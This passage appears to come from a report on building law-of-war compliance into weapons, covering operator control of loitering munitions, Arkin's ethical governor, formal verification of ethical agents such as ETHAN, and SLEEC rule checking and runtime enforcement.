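The main argument for leaving the rules to the operator is that a person can recognise exceptions no designer foresaw, such as a crew climbing out of a vehicle with their hands up or a school bus breaking down beside it. An operator can also hold fire even when an attack would be lawful. Shereshevsky notes that the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that forces often refrain for moral or practical reasons. He worries that software which produces targets much faster will erode this restraint.

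Human judgement also fails under stress. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. A built-in veto might have prevented that attack.

Responsibility is also clearer when one identifiable person authorises each strike, because an investigator can ask what the operator saw and why they went ahead. It is less clear if the operator's link to the weapon fails. Mako considers it legally unresolved whether responsibility would then fall on the commander, the operator who lost the connection or the contractor whose algorithm misidentified a civilian.

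Cost is another argument, at least for the cheapest weapons. Mako describes how hard it is to fit complex audit logs into expendable drones that sell for €499 plus tax. If a secure recorder cost €50, it would add 10 per cent to the price of such a drone, but less than 0.1 per cent to the price of a SkyStriker, which Shephard lists at $105,000.

The cost per weapon of producing evidence for a certifier depends on how many are sold. If the evidence cost €5 million and 10,000 units were sold, it would add €500 to each, doubling the price of the cheap drone and barely changing that of the SkyStriker. The German armed forces have an option on a five-figure number of FV-014s, according to Rheinmetall's *Major order worth billions* (2026), so they could spread the expense similarly. Makers of cheap drones would have more trouble, because they change their designs often and might have to repeat the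 work each time.

Some features can be put in the ground station instead of on the drone. The station can check a designated target against a list of hospitals and record the video and the operator's commands, and one station serves many drones. But it stops recording when it loses its link to the drone, which is when investigators would most need a record.

### Differences between countries

Mako places national practices on a spectrum. He thinks the United States has the most mature publicly documented examples of building legal review into software, testing and development. Europe pursues similar aims through weapons reviews, procurement requirements and funding conditions, but its industry is fragmented. China has prioritised developing capabilities quickly, and outsiders can hardly assess its safeguards. Israel relies mainly on the operator's judgement, and Russia publishes too little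 for him to judge its industry.

Because the comparison depends on public documents, it partly measures openness. A country that kept good safeguards secret would do badly, and one whose documents described better safeguards than its weapons had could do well. The line between Europe and Israel also looks less clear for loitering munitions than for Mako's categories as a whole. He presents the FV-014 as a prominent European example of compliance by design, but the safeguards he names are that an operator stays involved, observes the target and can abort. The Israeli munitions have the same safeguards, yet he calls their compliance an operator practice.

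## Arkin's ethical governor: a software veto before the weapon fires

With loitering munitions, it is up to the operator to follow the code of conduct. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his ethical governor to put the code into a robot's software, where it can veto an attack. He intended it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, so there might be no operator to catch its mistakes.

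The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. The final report, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an opinion survey, a design and a prototype tested in simulation. In the survey, 56 per cent of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, but 59 per cent thought such a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical participant was a young man who liked robots, so the public may think differently.

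### Between the controller and the weapon

A robot's behavioural controller turns sensor data into commands, such as one to release a bomb. Normally these commands go straight to the actuators, the mechanisms that carry them out. Arkin's team placed the governor between the controller and the actuators. It lets a permitted attack through and blocks a forbidden one, in which case the robot carries on with its mission. It also notifies the operator and the planning software, which can look for another approach. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

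For each proposed attack, the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then tests these statements against the rules.

### How the software stores a rule

The team called each stored rule a constraint. This is the one that protects cultural landmarks:

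| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The ban on attacking cultural property, such as religious buildings |
| Status | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The logical form is true if the robot has identified its target and the target is near a landmark. When a prohibition's logical form is true, the governor blocks the attack. The descriptions do not affect the decision, but the governor uses them to show an operator why it blocked an attack. Another field sorts constraints into classes, such as discrimination (the team's word for distinction) or proportionality, so that the software can process them in order.

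The 300-metre hospital rule would fit this format easily. As with that rule, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a landmark and how close is too close.

The governor stores its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory holds the law of war and standing rules of engagement. Changing the coded law requires "two-key" permission, so nobody can rewrite it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, so a commander can adapt them without changing the coded law.

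*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) adds a "responsibility advisor" that prepares the operator before a mission. It displays every obligation to use force and any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts them one by one and types their name to take responsibility. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user. The test could confirm that the right rules appeared on the screen, but not that the advisor would make operators obey the law more often.

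### From proposed attack to permission

The governor evaluates an attack only if the robot has authorisation, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. The perception software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty. The target's certainty must then reach a threshold set before the mission. If it is too low, the robot may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.

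Next come the prohibitions. The governor tests them all, and a single true one is enough to block the attack. If none is true, it looks for an obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one obligation must be true. If *F* stands for a prohibition and *O* for an obligation, the rule so far is:

identified AND NOT (*F*₁ OR … OR *F*ₘ) AND (*O*₁ OR … OR *O*ₙ)

The law permits attacks on enemy combatants but doesn't require them. Arkin and colleagues think a robot should need more than legal permission to kill, so their robot must also have an order. It therefore holds fire by default, and an investigator can trace each attack to an order.

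This default protects civilians if a commander forgets to enter an obligation, because the robot then holds fire, but it doesn't stop an attack that violates a prohibition the programmer forgot to include.

Finally, the governor chooses a weapon and a release position. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries the positions from which that weapon would succeed. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

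The procedure stops at the first weapon that would cause an acceptable amount of damage, even if a smaller weapon would cause less.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack.

The first scenario recreated an incident from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery inside the kill zone, and the controller ordered an attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, found that the prohibition applied and blocked the attack.

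In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the orders required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected release positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital. It chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which counted as acceptable for a target of this importance.

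A human commander might have chosen differently. In the team's invented weapon data, a GBU-12 had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had only a 20 per cent chance but endangered civilians within 20 feet. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the convoy is:

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

If the taxi was more than 20 feet away, one option had a 59 per cent chance of success and would not endanger the taxi, while the other had a 90 per cent chance but might kill a civilian. The duty of precautions requires attackers to consider such alternatives. The governor did not compare them because it had already accepted the bomb.

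Both scenarios show the logic working as designed on cases that the designers chose. In both, the drone identified the enemy correctly.

### Overriding the governor

An operator acting alone can immediately stop an attack that the governor permits. Allowing an attack that it forbids requires authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, after the operator has reviewed and ticked off each violated constraint. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding a prohibition and suggest that it may be wise to omit this option, so that the system can err only by not firing. Omitting it would also rule out lawful exceptions that nobody foresaw.

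The published logic combines the governor's decision and the override in an "exclusive or", so an active override reverses the decision. This is risky for an emergency stop. An operator might override a permitted attack because a bus is approaching, and a moment later the governor might detect the bus and withdraw permission itself. If the override is still active, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon can fire. The two-person check should prevent this, but a stop command that always blocks firing would be safer.

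### Correct logic, wrong labels

If the labels are right, the constraints are complete and the weapon cannot fire without the governor's permission, no attack will break the coded rules unless someone overrides them. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination a major assumption. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

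As with the SA-22s, even a good classifier produces many false labels where military vehicles are rare. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. The governor will block attacks on any of those civilian vehicles that are near a hospital or a landmark. For the others, it has a vehicle labelled as the enemy's, an order to attack and no prohibition, so it permits attacks on civilians even though it applies its rules correctly.

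A confidence threshold may not help, because the classifier's reported certainty can also be wrong. If engineers calibrated it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, it may report 98 per cent certainty in an area where most vehicles are civilian and only 49 per cent of those it flags as military really are. All of those flags would pass a 95 per cent threshold.

A stricter threshold reduces mistakes but misses more real targets. Suppose it lowered recognition of military vehicles to 80 per cent and false flags to 0.2 per cent. The classifier would then flag 16 military and about two civilian vehicles, which is three fewer real targets and almost 18 fewer civilian vehicles than before. Schmitt and Schauss's objection to a single standard of certainty also applies here, because the governor's thresholds can differ between missions and types of object but stay the same for every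 attack within a mission, however many lives are at stake.

A second sensor could help much more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would label about 18 military vehicles and, on average, less than 0.5 civilian vehicles as military. But a tarpaulin over a civilian truck might cause both sensors to misclassify it.

For 98 per cent of flags to be correct in this area, while the classifier still recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.04 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to test the classifier on about 7,600 civilian vehicles without a single false flag.

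### Weighing harm against military advantage

Minimising damage is closer to the duty of precautions than to proportionality. The least harmful way to destroy a target can still cause excessive harm, and then the law forbids the attack. The governor therefore also needs a way to compare harm with military advantage.

Arkin's team used a table that gives the highest acceptable level of collateral damage for each rating of a target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies low damage, a 3 or 4 medium damage, and a 5 high damage. The team described these values as purely hypothetical.

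The table makes a comparison, but people have to make the difficult judgements that go into it. They have to decide whether a taxi with two passengers counts as low damage, and they have to rate the target, whose value can change during the mission. A convoy carrying ammunition to a battle matters less once the battle is over, but its rating stays the same until someone updates it. The top rating is especially troubling because the table sets no upper limit on "high" damage, while the law exempts no target from proportionality.

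So the table applies a value judgement that someone has already made, which is consistent with Koch's view that engineers cannot currently turn proportionality into an algorithm. This may be good enough for a fixed target in stable surroundings, where a commander can make the judgement shortly before the attack. It is much less convincing for a drone that spends hours looking for targets nobody has assessed.

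More elaborate models have the same problem. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulated a human and an AI agent jointly weighing collateral damage against military advantage. The balance was lawful at first but proved fragile under high uncertainty. The calculated military advantage fell sharply, partly because the model tied it to the authority delegated to the team, even though the value of destroying a convoy does not depend on who has the authority to order it.

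### Schieman's three difficulties

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy, thinks the problem goes well beyond proportionality. In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), he identifies three difficulties that a machine must overcome to follow the law of war.

The first is that legal rules range from very concrete to very abstract, and may permit, require or forbid, while a computer command states exactly what to do and when. To handle this, the governor turns every rule into a prohibition or an obligation with a condition that is either true or false. This works for a list of protected sites, but it is hard to see what single condition would capture the duty to take all feasible precautions.

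The second difficulty is interpreting the words of the law. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and what this rule demands depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Arkin's design leaves such questions to the people who write the constraints. Today's language models interpret words in context far better than the software of 2009 did, but a governor that used one would lose the advantage of rules that anyone can read and check.

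Schieman calls the third difficulty global reasoning, because nobody can apply one rule without considering others. For example, the law protects medical vehicles marked with a red cross. In counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often allowed attacks on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to reconcile these rules of engagement with the purpose of the protection. The governor resolves every conflict by letting any prohibition override all obligations. The result is predictable, but programmers must write every exception into the rules beforehand.

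Schieman also considers a reply on Arkin's behalf, that a machine need only behave lawfully and doesn't have to follow rules in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy for it, but warns that a model trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something that only resembles the ban on targeting civilians, and that nobody could tell by inspecting the model. This is a good argument against relying on trained models alone. It applies to a trained classifier that supplies the labels, but not to the governor's own rules, which are explicit. Arkin and colleagues deliberately kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components.

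Arkin had acknowledged much of this earlier. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), he wrote that ethical rules are abstract and imprecise, often conflict, and may leave the right action unclear even when they apply. His main answer is "bounded morality", the idea that a machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations it was designed for. In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in Communications of the ACM, he suggests missions such as countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would use these weapons alongside soldiers in intense wars between states and keep them out of counter-insurgencies, where they would meet more civilians.

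This answer works if commanders stay within the limits. A robot guarding an empty border strip needs few rules and will rarely have to interpret them. But if refugees start to cross the strip, the robot is outside its operating conditions and may be unable to detect that.

### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin argues that autonomous robots could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers, though never perfectly. He relies heavily on a 2006 report on troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

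A robot would not act out of anger or revenge, and it would not need to shoot first to save itself. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, combine information faster and avoid the human tendency to make new facts fit their expectations. They might also report crimes by the soldiers beside them. The argument about self-preservation seems the strongest, because it depends least on future technology. An army can order a machine to wait until someone fires at it, and if that goes badly, the army loses only the machine.

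The survey shows that people often fall short, but robots have no record to compare with theirs. It also measured attitudes and abuse, not mistakes like the Kunduz crew's misidentification of a building. A governor could prevent many deliberate crimes, but it can prevent misidentification only if its maps and sensors are right. The survey was also conducted during a counter-insurgency, a type of war in which Arkin would not use these weapons. His best evidence of human failure is therefore of little help in estimating how much robots would improve conduct in the wars he has in mind.

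The philosopher Don Howard's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls parts of Arkin's architecture dated but defends the standard that a robot should do better than the average soldier. That is a sensible standard for a single attack, but total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If robots halved the share of attacks that were unlawful but a force attacked three times as often, unlawful attacks would rise by 50 per cent. In Arkin's survey, 69 per cent of participants thought robots would make it easier to start wars.

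In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls his work on these problems "baby-steps" and supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. He opposes an immediate ban because it could prevent research that might save civilians.

### After the prototype

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with such an ethical governor, though one could exist in secret, because militaries rarely publish the logic that controls their weapons. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback". In 2017, he thought battlefield use of ethical software was probably a decade or two away.

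Some newer systems help operators without giving software a veto. Athena AI, a commercial product, labels objects on a screen, and a person decides whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues used it in the experiments reported in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

Researchers have continued to develop the governor idea, and some have tried to prove mathematically that such components follow their rules. Galliott and Scholz propose "MinAI", a simpler version that would only recognise and avoid protected symbols, protected places and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. It is simpler because it would not have to establish that a target is lawful. But it could still miss a hospital without a visible emblem, like the one in Kunduz.

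*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that governors judge individual actions or short plans, and proposes tracking how far a system's behaviour departs from acceptable conduct over time. A governor can approve fifty attacks because each causes little collateral damage, without counting the total harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would give people a larger role by requiring both a commander and a legal officer to approve designated types of attack. That could supply the legal judgement that Arkin's logic lacks, if both have time to make it.

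## Mathematical proof that decision software follows its rules

Arkin's team ran the ethical governor through two simulated missions, and it followed its rules in both. This is weak evidence that it would follow them in other missions. More simulations would help, but testers can try only some of the situations a program might meet. Formal verification aims to cover all of them by proving mathematically that a model of the program satisfies a precisely stated property. Most of the research so far deals with civilian drones and care robots, but the methods would work in much the same way on a weapon's decision logic.

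### Searching every state

Model checking is one of the main types of formal verification. Engineers write a model that defines the states a program can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. They express the rule as a property, a statement in logic about those states. The model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and tests the property along the way. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model.

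Suppose a weapon's control program stores the aim point and a flag for whether the aim point has passed the 300-metre hospital check. The operator can select an aim point, run the check or fire. The property is:

□(fire → the current aim point has passed the check)

The box means "always", and the arrow means "only if". Testers would probably select a target, run the check, fire and see nothing wrong. A model checker would also cover the sequence of selecting a tank in open country, passing the check, moving the aim point to a hospital and firing. If the programmer forgot to clear the flag when the aim point moves, the property fails, and these four steps are the counterexample.

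The search can become too large because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Twenty variables allow about a million states, and 40 allow about a trillion. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) lists this "state space explosion" as one of the method's two obvious drawbacks, along with the work of writing the model. Engineers keep the search manageable by simplifying the model, for example by replacing the exact distance to a hospital with "too close" or "far enough", but then they have to make sure that the simplification hides no real error.

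In theorem proving, a person and a software tool construct a general proof together instead of searching through possible states, so the proof can cover infinitely many of them. Luckcuck cites a proof that a ground rover will not collide with obstacles, in which the software completed 85 per cent of the steps automatically. Theorem proving suits rules about distances, but it requires more expertise than a search, and the result is harder to explain to someone without mathematical training.

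### An aircraft that ranks its principles

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to ETHAN, a programming language for software that makes the high-level decisions of an uncrewed aircraft. Conventional control software flies the aircraft. The decision-making program, or agent, has beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "the fuel is low", which may be false. Its desires are long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. Programmers supply plans that tell the agent what to do for a given goal in a given situation. The program represents all of this explicitly, so a property to be checked can refer to what the agent believes and which plan it chose. Such a property would be hard to write for a large neural network.

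In normal flight, the agent uses plans that engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. If it has no suitable plan, or its current plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and the agent picks the least bad one.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) define an abstract ethical principle, written E*φ*, to mean that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *φ* to be false. If *φ* is "no person comes to harm", the agent should neither harm people nor let them come to harm. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. In their example, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Engineers turn these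 abstract principles into concrete ones for each phase of flight, such as "do not collide with people".

When comparing two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst violation is less serious. If they tie, it compares how many violations of that rank each plan has, then moves down the ranks until it finds a difference.

One scenario is an emergency landing with little fuel. The original version has three possible landing sites, and Dennis and Fisher later added an empty field. The table lists all four from best to worst, with 5 as the most serious rank:

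| Landing site | Principles at risk (rank) |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule on low flying (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent lands in the empty field if it can. Otherwise it prefers the road to the power lines, because landing at either endangers critical infrastructure, but landing among the power lines also causes a violation of rank 3. It chooses the field with people last, although landing there violates only two principles and landing among the power lines violates four.

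Dennis and Fisher used model checking to confirm that the agent chose as they wanted for every combination of available sites. Four sites allow only 15 combinations with at least one available, so a tester could have tried them all, but 20 sites would allow more than a million.

The ranking of plans ignores how severe or likely each violation of a principle is. A slight risk to one person therefore counts as worse than near-certain damage to a power line that supplies a hospital. This makes the method unsuitable for judging proportionality.

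Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the aircraft operates only in civilian settings. In a weapon, holding fire would usually violate none of these principles, so the agent would never attack unless the policy also ranked mission failure. Someone would then have to decide whether that failure is worse than endangering a civilian. ETHAN seems more useful for military decisions in which every option carries some risk, such as where to bring down a loitering munition that has lost its data link and is running out of power.

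### What the model checker proved about ETHAN

The original proof concerned a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. A left turn violates the right-turn rule, a return to base risks a collision with an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks collisions with an aircraft and with objects on the ground. The agent turns left, and if that fails, it returns to base.

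The model checker covered every case in which these plans succeed or fail and the intruder appears or disappears at any moment. For each principle *φ*, it checked a property of this form:

□(the chosen plan violates *φ* → every untried plan violates *φ* or something at least as serious)

Each of the four checks explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open how well it would scale.

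Dennis and colleagues summarise the result as proof that the agent acts unethically only if all its other options are even less ethical. The four properties are slightly weaker, because they also allow the agent to act unethically when its other options are equally bad. In the landing scenario, an agent that chose the power lines over the road would still satisfy properties of this form, because the road also endangers critical infrastructure. The researchers note that additional properties could establish that the agent always picks the best plan. A certifier would need to read the exact formulas, because a summary in words can overstate what was proved.

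The certifier, or anyone else with the technical skill, could also repeat the check, because Dennis and Fisher have put the landing example and the tools online.

### A robot, two people and a hole

The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine", which simulates each action open to a robot and selects the one with the least harmful predicted outcome. They tested it with small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a goal while others, standing in for people, headed for a hole in the ground. The first robot could save them by moving into their path, which made them turn aside. It always succeeded when one "person" was in danger, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

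A physical robot can be in infinitely many positions, so a model checker cannot search them all. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the engine in Java and put it in a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They don't report how long the checking took, but they built the whole prototype in less than a week.

They proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that if it believes a person is in danger and has a safe path to that person, the person never falls into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. Using a second tool that calculates probabilities, they found that the first person never fell and the second fell about 72 per cent of the time.

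On the grid, the robot always saved at least one person, while on a real floor it did so in 58 per cent of runs. The grid did not closely match the experiment, since the robot could cross it in a single move. But a certifier who saw only the proof would have greatly overestimated the physical robot's performance.

The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible cases. The engine selected an action that would put a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too. This proof is more useful because it doesn't depend on the layout of the grid, though it still relies on the engine's predictions, which the researchers supplied.

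### Rules with exceptions

All of these proofs need rules to check the software against. ETHAN's developers wrote their own, with scenarios based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a way to involve more people in writing the rules. They call the resulting rules SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

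A team starts with general principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It finds something concrete to stand for each principle, such as asking for consent, and links it to something the robot can do, such as recognising speech. This produces preliminary rules. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, users and others then look for problems and conflicts, and the team adds exceptions until nobody raises new concerns. Townsend and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot that helps people get dressed. They admit that participants may never agree on some questions.

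*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) adds steps for checking the rules, building them into the agent and verifying the result. If any step fails permanently, the team cancels the project, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a positive outcome.

A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that", often with a time limit. An exception, called a defeater, begins with "unless" and can replace or cancel the usual response. In one of Calinescu and colleagues' rules, a home care robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not agree to the call, the defeater applies and the robot must not call for four minutes.

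Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The two rules conflict if a person falls and refuses help and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, because the robot must then call by the third minute but not before the fourth. A model checker finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language and searching for situations in which no behaviour satisfies both. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this one by shortening the ban on calling to one minute.

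A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set of rules at once, and it revealed a more disturbing problem. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would not call for help when someone needed it most. The solution was to apply the defeater only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore be able to detect responsiveness, which places a new demand on its hardware and perception software.

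The tool also finds conflicts that depend on timing. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient changes what they consent to while a system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. Continuing would violate the new consent, but stopping would violate the duty to monitor the patient.

Military rules could conflict in the same way. One rule might require a drone to fire within two minutes when a patrol under attack calls for support, while another forbids it to fire within 300 metres of a hospital. If the attackers are next to a hospital, the drone cannot obey both. Arkin's governor settles all such cases in advance, because any prohibition overrides every obligation. A SLEEC tool would instead show the conflict to lawyers and commanders before deployment. They could still give the hospital rule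 priority, but they might add an exception for a hospital that has lost its legal protection after a warning.

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check a design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of the care robot that is allowed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The tool produced a counterexample that shows this design violates the rules. In it, someone falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes more than four minutes to call for help.

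### Enforcing the rules during operation

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents software that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working. The software represents the rules as an abstract state machine. An ordinary state machine moves between a fixed list of states, such as "waiting" and "moving", while the states of an abstract one can contain richer data. At each step, the machine evaluates statements of the form "if this condition holds, make this change". Engineers can analyse this model in advance and then run it directly alongside the robot. They don't have to translate it into another program by hand, which removes one source of error.

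The enforcement software reads the robot's situation, runs the model for one step and gets a list of obligations. It converts these into tasks and sends them to the robot, where they take priority over the robot's existing plan.

The test case was a robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. It had nine rules, which the researchers revised after interviews with four academic experts. One rule applies when a patient is not exercising. The robot normally waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one on the list.

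The researchers generated 750 random situations and used the rules to work out the correct obligations in each. The software was right every time. By the same calculation as for the SA-22 labels, this excludes an error rate of 0.4 per cent or more in such situations at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The 750 tests are good evidence, but not a proof. The nine rules contain 23 clauses. If each clause depended on its own yes-or-no condition, there would be more than eight million combinations, and the tests would cover less than 0.01 per cent of them. De Sanctis and colleagues also used tools that search the model for conflicting changes and for rules that can never apply.

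The software added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. That hardly matters in a rehabilitation centre, but a SkyStriker diving at 300 knots covers about 12 metres in 76 milliseconds. A weapon's designers would have to include this distance in the safety margin. Running the model took less than 2 milliseconds on average, and passing data between programs took most of the rest. In further tests with invented rules, the time to run the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses in a rulebook would make this part about four times slower.

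The tests simulated the robot's perception, so they could not show what happens when a camera mistakes a resting patient for an injured one. The enforcement software also relies on the robot to carry out its instructions. A weapon would need a stronger safeguard, such as a physical interlock.

### Checking the orders

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on writing orders for maritime robots in a form that software can check. A commander writes the mission as a series of goals in a fixed vocabulary and attaches constraints, such as requiring human permission before certain actions. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, and the order specifies what to do next in each case. Software checks the order for contradictions and breaches of the constraints before the mission begins.

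An ETHAN agent chooses among plans that nobody has approved individually, whereas this approach leaves the choices to a naval commander, who can read every branch of the mission in advance. That fits military practice well, because the commander remains responsible for a specific order. It also makes the robot less flexible, since it has no approved response to a situation that the order doesn't cover.

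The two kinds of check also cover different errors, so a navy would need both. Checking an order can reveal that a commander forgot to require permission before an attack. A model checker could establish that the robot's software will wait for permission, which checking the order cannot show.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof that an agent's decisions follow its rules does not check whether the agent's beliefs are true. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". An agent proven to obey a rule against attacking hospitals could still destroy one if it misidentified its target, as the crew at Kunduz did.

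Researchers have often avoided this problem in their demonstrations. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed several systems, including ETHAN and Arkin's governor, and found that the case studies used very simple methods to interpret the situation or supplied the right information directly. ETHAN's planner, for instance, was a stand-in that the researchers had programmed for each scenario, with the violations already labelled. Perception remains an unsolved problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists verifying vision-based perception as a focus for the coming years and predicts that it will need a mixture of formal methods, simulation and testing.

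The model can also differ from the machine, a problem Luckcuck calls the "reality gap". Some model checkers reduce it by examining the program itself instead of a separate description, as Dennis and colleagues did with ETHAN. But they still need a model of the world around the program, which may include assumptions such as that a drone turns instantly or that a radio message always arrives. Engineers can partly make up for this by monitoring the assumptions during operation and switching to a safe mode when one fails. They can also combine proof with simulation, as Fisher, Jump and their co-authors did to produce certification evidence for uncrewed aircraft.

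Even crude models can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study of 33 software faults from a robot's field tests, in which a simple simulation reproduced all but one. This suggests that many faults lie in the software's logic rather than in fine physical detail. But reproducing a known fault is easier than finding an unknown one, so the study does not show that a simulation would have caught those faults in advance.

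Finally, the rules may be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that was supposed to evacuate its residents during a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, an ethical doctrine that forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The developers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. Residents needed light to get out, so the bad consequence was a means to the good one, and the software correctly applied its rules by not evacuating them.

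Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue against relying on approval from the people affected. Each line of the specification looked reasonable, and many people would have approved it. They recommend checking separately that the software implements its rules and that the rules give the right answer in specific scenarios. For a weapon, lawyers could write scenarios such as an unmarked clinic, a crew climbing out of a vehicle to surrender, or fighters shooting from a hospital after a warning. The lawyers would first have to agree on the right answer to each one. The smart home's developers could not initially agree on how to fix their specification.

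## Runtime monitors on uncrewed combat aircraft

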